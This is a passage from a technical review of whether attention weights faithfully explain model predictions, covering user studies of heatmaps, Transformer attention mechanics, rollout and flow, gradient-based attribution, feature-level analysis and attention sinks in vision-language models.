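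However, models with more human-like attention do not always perform better. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compares models' attention with eye-tracking data from 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. For LSTM and convolutional models, greater similarity to human attention was associated with better answers. This did not hold for XLNet, a Transformer, which gave the best answers.

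### Sensible maps that miss the influential word

Zhong and colleagues' other collection, MPQA, covers what one party in a news text feels toward another. Its marked passages are longer, so the researchers asked crowd workers to judge the attention maps. The workers compared the ordinary model's map with the map from the model trained on marked words, for sentences that both models had classified correctly and with some confidence.

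In about 700 judgements, workers called the ordinary map sensible 87.9 percent of the time and the trained one 93.3 percent. They preferred the trained map in 34.7 percent of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0 percent, with no preference in the rest. Training on marked words therefore made the maps more plausible. But workers also accepted nearly nine in ten of the ordinary maps, so we can't learn much from their approval. Selecting confident, correct answers probably raised both models' ratings too.

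To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" marker and noted which replacement lowered the model's confidence the most. They then checked the words in order of attention weight, highest first, until they reached that word. For the trained model, this took 16.98 checks on average, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the weight. That is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, although people had called 93.3 percent of this model's maps sensible.

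This is possible because one part of the training objective rewards the right classification and another rewards attention on the marked words, but neither requires the information behind the classification to come from those words. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model may have "a pathway separate from attention". In their model, the output layer receives only the weighted average, so any such pathway has to run through the hidden states.

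Suppose a film review includes the words "dull, says the Gazette", and nearly all the Gazette's reviews in the training data are negative. The BiLSTM can carry information about "Gazette" into the hidden state at "dull". If attention puts most of its weight on that state, the map highlights "dull". Readers would find this sensible, even though replacing "Gazette" would change the model's prediction and replacing "dull" might not.

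Like leave-one-out removal, the test on MPQA misses redundancy when several words each express the feeling. This limitation could add many probes but does not easily explain a result worse than chance.

On GFBF, the same training did make the maps faithful by this measure. For correct predictions, the number of probes needed to find the most influential word fell from 8.46 to 2.02. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of the length of the marked passages. Annotators marked fewer than two words on average for GFBF and more than four for MPQA, including words a classifier may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

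### What agreement with people can establish

Attention weights that closely match human judgements fall on relevant parts of the input. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding the object that a caption mentions, but the MPQA result illustrates that a matching map is not necessarily faithful. The match is even weaker evidence of faithfulness when the network was trained to produce it, because the network may have learned to produce human-looking maps without changing what it relies on. The GFBF result shows that training can change both the maps and what the network relies on, but Zhong and colleagues had to replace words to find that out.

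A map that matches human judgement poorly can still be faithful to the model. In one example from Ramanishka and colleagues, a model captions a video of a skier "a woman is skating on the snow". Their map for "skating" mainly highlights patches of snow, with little emphasis on the skier, which they suggest could explain the wrong verb. The map would score badly against a box drawn around the skier, even though it may correctly show what produced the word. Researchers who choose between explanation methods by how well they agree with people therefore risk rejecting the maps that reveal a model's mistakes.

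Das and colleagues also point out that there is no single correct human map. If the question is what animal is in a picture, any region that includes the cat is enough to answer it. The smallest sufficient region is hard to define, because people can usually still answer after some of its pixels are blacked out. A model could therefore rely on a different part of the cat from the one people uncovered, and neither would be wrong.

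### Do the maps help anyone?

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested real attention weights with potential users. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, with help from an XLNet classifier. The interface showed the classifier's predicted category and probability, and highlighted words in the abstract according to the last layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighting had been.

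Carvallo and colleagues report that the experts rated the probability above 4 on average, while average ratings for the highlighting were between 1.57 and 2.58. The ratings also depended on how the interface displayed the weights, so a low rating can reflect the display as well as the weights. For systematic reviews, colored backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, although bars show the sizes of the weights more precisely. With only five experts, the exact numbers are uncertain. The study measured how helpful the experts found the maps, not whether the maps improved their decisions.

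In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention maps help people predict when a model will succeed or fail. They divided 180 participants into nine groups and showed them bird photographs with an image classifier's predictions. Eight of the groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. Participants then judged which test images the classifier would get right.

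Akula and Zhu calculated two percentages. Justified positive trust is the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the classifier to get right. Justified negative trust is the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on eight images and wrong on four. A participant who expects it to be right on six of the eight and wrong on one of the four has 75 percent justified positive trust and 25 percent justified negative trust. Akula and Zhu's measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two percentages.

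None of the five groups that saw heatmaps differed significantly from the group without explanations in trust or reliance. Two other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. One names concepts that affected the prediction, such as stripes, and the other shows how the image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Akula and Zhu give no effect sizes for trust or reliance, and with about 20 people per group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The differences in satisfaction were large. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other methods' between 6.1 and 7.4.

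The study is narrower than its title. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and the five heatmaps, which Akula and Zhu call "attention based explanations", came from gradients, removing parts of the image and similar techniques. The results are evidence about showing people heatmaps, and they apply to attention weights only if the source of the heatmap makes no difference. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier studies, that heatmaps for image classifiers are faithful, and did not check this for their own classifier.

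In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled faithfulness directly by simulating the AI. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley. A heatmap highlighted this stretch with a degree of accuracy that the researchers set. Participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge, which they could have done with a film review or a photograph of a bird.

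| Overlap of the heatmap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would get 50 percent of the decisions right. Participants did significantly worse with the 70 and 55 percent heatmaps than with fully correct ones, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. So faithfulness matters to users, at least when it falls far enough. But even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the decisions, and nearly half of those 23 could not name the pattern the AI used.

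People's impressions were a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI's decisions. Their ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most of the correlations were close to zero when the heatmaps were less accurate. Baer and colleagues found that more than a third of the participants with the least accurate heatmaps still said they understood how the AI worked, although their group predicted its decisions barely better than chance.

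## Attention weights in Transformers and current language models

The 2019 experiments mostly tested recurrent networks with one or two layers of attention. A Transformer uses attention in every layer to move information between tokens, and has no recurrent encoder. It computes hundreds of sets of weights for each token, so anyone who wants a single attention map has to pick one set or combine them.

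### Queries, keys and values

Each set of weights comes from a head. The head multiplies every token's hidden state xᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values, αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write this for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token. In a language model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

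Transformers divide the raw attention scores because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. For vectors with 64 entries, the divisor is 8. Raw scores of 16 and 8 would give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, while the scaled scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73 and 0.27. When one token has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores hardly changes the weighted average, so training can adjust the scores only slowly.

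| | Additive attention (Bahdanau and colleagues) | Learned-query pooling (Lin and colleagues) | Scaled dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | decoder's previous state | learned vector, the same for every text | computed from token i |
| Vector scored | hidden state hⱼ | hidden state hⱼ | key kⱼ |
| Score | vᵀ tanh(Ws + Uhⱼ) | w · tanh(Whⱼ) | qᵢ · kⱼ / √d |
| Vector averaged | hidden state hⱼ | hidden state hⱼ | value vⱼ |
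| Sets of weights | one per output word | one per learned query | one per token, in every head of every layer |

The two older designs score and average the same vectors. A Transformer scores each token's key but averages the tokens' values, so a large weight means only that a key matched a query well.

Wu, Nguyen and Ong used both kinds of attention in one classifier in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020). The classifier has six Transformer layers with eight heads each and a pooling layer on top. For a film review sentence of 19 tokens, the average length in their data, the pooling layer computes one set of 19 weights, while the Transformer layers compute 912 sets.

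Language models have more heads. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers of 32 heads each, which gives 512 attention maps for each token.

### Why a single map says less

Attention is not the only route through a Transformer. Each layer adds the heads' outputs to the vector the token already has, through what is called a residual connection:

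new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σ over heads (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ)

The values here include each head's final learned matrix. If the token's own vector has length 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 1, the attention weights describe only the added vector. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, again without using attention weights. In a 2021 paper on models that predict masked words, Kobayashi and colleagues took residual connections and normalization into account and found that attention between tokens affects the hidden states less than researchers had assumed. They suggest this is why replacing the learned attention patterns often does little harm.

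Value vectors also differ in length. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2, so the second token contributes two and a half times as much with a quarter of the weight. The Transformer translation model whose end marker had a value vector of almost zero length was an extreme case.

After the first layer, the vector at "dull" also contains information from other tokens. Recurrent encoders have the same problem, but a Transformer mixes information between tokens again in every layer. An attention map from layer 10 shows which positions a head drew on, but the vectors at those positions may contain information from any token that could reach them through earlier layers.

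Finally, much of the attention weight falls on tokens that carry little meaning, such as the start-of-text marker, a comma or a line break. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Dangal and Shakya found one while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was 87 percent lower than on a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions back, it was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because in their sampling that position could be the start of the text. They left this distance out of their analysis.

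### Rollout, flow and vector lengths

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), one of them, rollout, assumes that each layer combines the tokens' identities linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, gives half of every token's weight to the token itself to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices together.

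Suppose a text has the two tokens "dull" and "film", and a model has two layers:

| | Weight on "dull" | Weight on "film" | With residual, "dull" | With residual, "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at "dull" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, at "film" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, at "film" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The raw map of layer 2 gives "dull" a weight of 0.2. Rollout sums both paths from "film" in the top layer back to the word "dull", which gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Most of that total comes from the path through the position of "film", which had already received information from "dull" in the first layer.

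Flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could run from the top to each input token. The smallest weight on a path limits how much the path can carry. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) explains this limit and uses the method to trace a translation decoder's attention to the source words. In the example, the two paths to "dull" carry 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.5 in total, and the paths to "film" carry 0.7 in total.

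Abnar and Zuidema found that both methods agreed with gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did, and that flow was the more reliable method. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that this evaluation compared the methods only with raw attention. They left flow out of their own experiments because it was too slow.

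Wu and colleagues developed a similar tracing method that ignores residual connections. In the example, it would give "dull" a score of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76 instead of 0.44, so ignoring these connections changes the result considerably. They found that words with high traced scores tended to have strong emotional meaning in a lexicon of human ratings. This makes the maps plausible for sentiment analysis, but the lexicon doesn't show what the model used.

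None of these methods accounts for the size of the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) replace the weight α with ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that a token adds, where f(x) is the token's transformed vector. This measure exposes a sink that has a large weight but a tiny value vector. It doesn't measure what later layers do with the vector a token adds, and like the weight, it is never negative.

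### Relevance and gradients

To explain a particular answer, a method has to start from the output. Relevance propagation takes the answer's score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer down to the input. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit's value, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. Chefer and colleagues calculate this relevance for every head, combine it with the gradient, remove negative contributions and carry the result through the layers. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, this can produce one map for the answer "cat" and another for "dog", whereas a raw attention map is the same for both answers.

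A simpler score is the product of the attention weight and its gradient, which had done well in Serrano and Smith's removal tests. If "good" has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of −0.5 for the answer "negative", its score is −0.2. The negative score means that "good" is evidence against that answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how much that matters. For each input they took the token with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and removed it:

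ΔC = confidence in the answer before removal − confidence after

A word with a positive score should have a positive ΔC, meaning that removing the word lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. If the signs differ, that counts as a violation. One of the paper's Yelp examples contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classifies it as negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive weights. If "good" had the largest weight and removing it raised the confidence in "negative" from 0.90 to 0.95, ΔC would be −0.05, which would be a violation.

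They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets of texts and images, averaging over three ways of removing a token. The shares of violations for attention and its combinations with the gradient were:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
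| Weight × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

On image questions, the region with the most attention counted against the answer in two out of five cases. Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's failures to its lack of a sign. But the size of the gradient, shown in the last row, has no sign either and still removes many violations, probably by selecting a different token that has more effect on the answer. The test also counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so a token with no real effect would fail about half the time.

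The result shows that a high attention weight does not necessarily mean a word supported the answer. It does not show that the weights misrepresent the computation, since they were never meant to indicate whether a word counted for or against the answer. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length did not help, because the product is always positive. As Liu and colleagues added layers, violations became more common for nearly all methods. Multiplying the weight by the gradient worked less well on Transformers than on the simpler models.

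### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging all the heads treats them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned one coefficient θ per head. To score a source, such as a sentence in the prompt, they add up its attention weights across heads:

score of source s = Σ over heads θₕ × (attention from the answer to s in head h)

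Suppose head 1 gives sentence A a weight of 0.1 and sentence B 0.5, while head 2 gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Averaged over the two heads, A has the higher weight, 0.5 to 0.3. If the heads' weights are instead multiplied by coefficients of 2 and 0.1 and summed, B has the higher score, 1.01 to 0.29.

To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the language model 32 times on each of 2,000 training examples, each time hiding about half of the sources at random, and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources predicted these changes as well as possible. Hiding many sources at once also detects some redundancy that removing one source at a time misses. If two sentences each contain the answer, hiding one matters when the other is hidden too.

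The training takes 64,000 runs of the model, but after that a new answer requires no further runs. Even when the program has to recompute the attention weights, scoring takes less than half the time of a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to trace the final answers of a small DeepSeek reasoning model back to its written thoughts. They checked how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. The method consistently beat gradients and plain averages of attention, and did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for every answer. Plain averaging was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. In one answer about the distances of a kicker's field goals, it gave the highest score to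 a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned scores identified the relevant parts of the match report.

Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less important passages from the prompt, which improved answers to questions that require two passages.

Unlike raw weights, these scores predict the effects of specific removals, so they meet Madsen and colleagues' condition of agreement to a measured degree. It is less clear whether the models were trained on prompts with random pieces hidden, as the second condition requires. The scores show which passages an answer depends on, but not what the model did with them.

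### Shifting attention in language models

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights of language models to see whether the models' behavior changed too. Attention falls steeply with distance, and they wanted to know whether this limits a model's use of earlier text. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, relay information across a sentence. They tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, all small base models without instruction training.

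Some of their results did point to a role for these tokens. In OPT, replacing prepositions usually harmed the prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words. In GPT-2, inserting commas near clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens away by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random words. (The random words also went into random places, which may account for part of the difference.)

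For the main experiment they added a bonus δ to the score of every function token, in all layers and heads:

weights = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + δ if token j is a function token)

With δ = 2, the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16 percent) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B (24 percent). If attention to these tokens carried the information, the models should have made better use of earlier text.

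GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

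The experiment has several weaknesses. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise is also small for a bonus that multiplies the exponential of a score by 7.4. Either the function tokens already had most of the weight in the heads that attended to them, or later layers undid part of the change. Dangal and Shakya also report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", a term the method section defines only for the fall in attention, so it is unclear how directly the effects measure predictions.

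Dangal and Shakya also hid a made-up fact among three similar ones and counted how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5 percent. OPT's attention also fell less with distance, so this difference matches what the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that it runs the opposite way. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention is lower. This is better evidence for their view, although the facts were also further apart at those distances.

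The main experiment applies the same push to every head. Its null result counts against using average attention to measure a token's importance, including in programs that save memory by discarding the tokens with the least accumulated attention. The result does not rule out that particular heads matter a great deal.

### Where the scores come from

An attention map doesn't show why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, an Anthropic report, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier analysis had shown that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which they call "not a useful explanation".

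They now break up the score itself. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrites each hidden state as a sum of features, most of which are inactive at any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Because the score is a product of the two tokens' vectors, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ sᵢⱼ + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the attended token, and sᵢⱼ measures how well the head matches the two features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and sᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same decomposition and notes that sᵢⱼ depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text.

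For "Sally", the important heads gave higher attention scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' scores. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

In another example, the model answers whether the color of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

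These interventions are much more selective than adding a bonus in every head, and the answers changed as the explanation predicted. But the tests cover only a few hand-picked prompts. Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the heads in the "Sally" example, and they suspect that other heads compensate when only a few stop attending. Their method also explains scores rather than weights. A token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores too, and finding out why those were low still takes manual inspection.

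Other groups address the same problem without a complete list of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for simple features that one part of the model writes into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the part of an attention score that depends on an item's place in a list from the part that depends on its identity, and reports how much of the score neither part explains. In one example, this breakdown revealed partial matches with the wrong item that were hard to notice in the final weights.

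### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens, one for each patch, and feed them to a language model together with the question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, asked whether these models give wrong answers because they attend to the wrong part of the image. They used questions for which people had drawn a box around the evidence, such as a line of text in a scanned document.

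The early layers attended mainly to the question. Deeper layers put more weight on the patches inside the box than on the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how well attention weights distinguish the box from the rest of the image by calculating how often a randomly chosen patch inside it has more weight than a randomly chosen patch outside, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

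| Source of the attention | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 68.2% | 59.4% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| Second half | 78.0% | 79.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Selected layers, after cleaning | 83.6% | 85.2% | 79.1% | 81.2% |

For the last row, they used about 100 examples with boxes to choose the best tenth of the layers, and they smoothed out isolated bright patches. As with the alignment heads in speech translation, getting a good map required knowing in advance which parts of the model to use.

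They then darkened the parts of the image that these layers ignored and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points across eight models. LLaVA-NeXT 7B gained the most, from 38.5 to 49.6 percent, but for technical reasons its attention map came from a Qwen model, so this gain is little evidence about LLaVA's own attention. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own maps, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

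The experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues supports the claim that the heads draw on the right patches and the model still answers wrongly. This is narrower than their description of the models as seeing the evidence without believing it, because a weight on a patch cannot show whether the head extracted the detail needed to answer the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted things in altered pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. The last layer's attention was often in the right place, but the count still followed what the model had learned about normal animals.

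Such cases are more common in some tasks than in others. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 to questions about whether an object is in the picture. In about 15 percent of them, attention was concentrated on the right object. For example, the model attended only to the chair but answered that there was no chair. In about 22 percent of the correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day. Overall, the concentration of attention had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right.

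### Attention sinks in images

Some of the weight in these maps goes to patches that have nothing to do with the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same few background patches whether the current word is "knife" or "cup". At these patches, two of the hidden state's several thousand dimensions (1415 and 2533) have extremely large values. The same two dimensions are extremely large at the start-of-text marker, a well-known attention sink in language models. Kang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of sink have the same origin in the underlying language model.

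When they stopped the text tokens from attending to the sink patches, performance hardly changed, but it fell considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen patches. By Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the sinks also added much shorter vectors to the text tokens than other patches did. So some of the brightest patches in the map were among the least important. Liu, Chen and colleagues attributed the isolated bright patches they smoothed away to similar textures, but some of those may have been sinks too.

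Kang and colleagues then moved 60 percent of the weight on sinks to the other image patches, but only in heads that already attended mostly to informative parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on one question-answering benchmark and from 50.0 to 53.7 on another. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.2 and 2.3 points. When they moved the weight in all heads at once, LLaVA could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.
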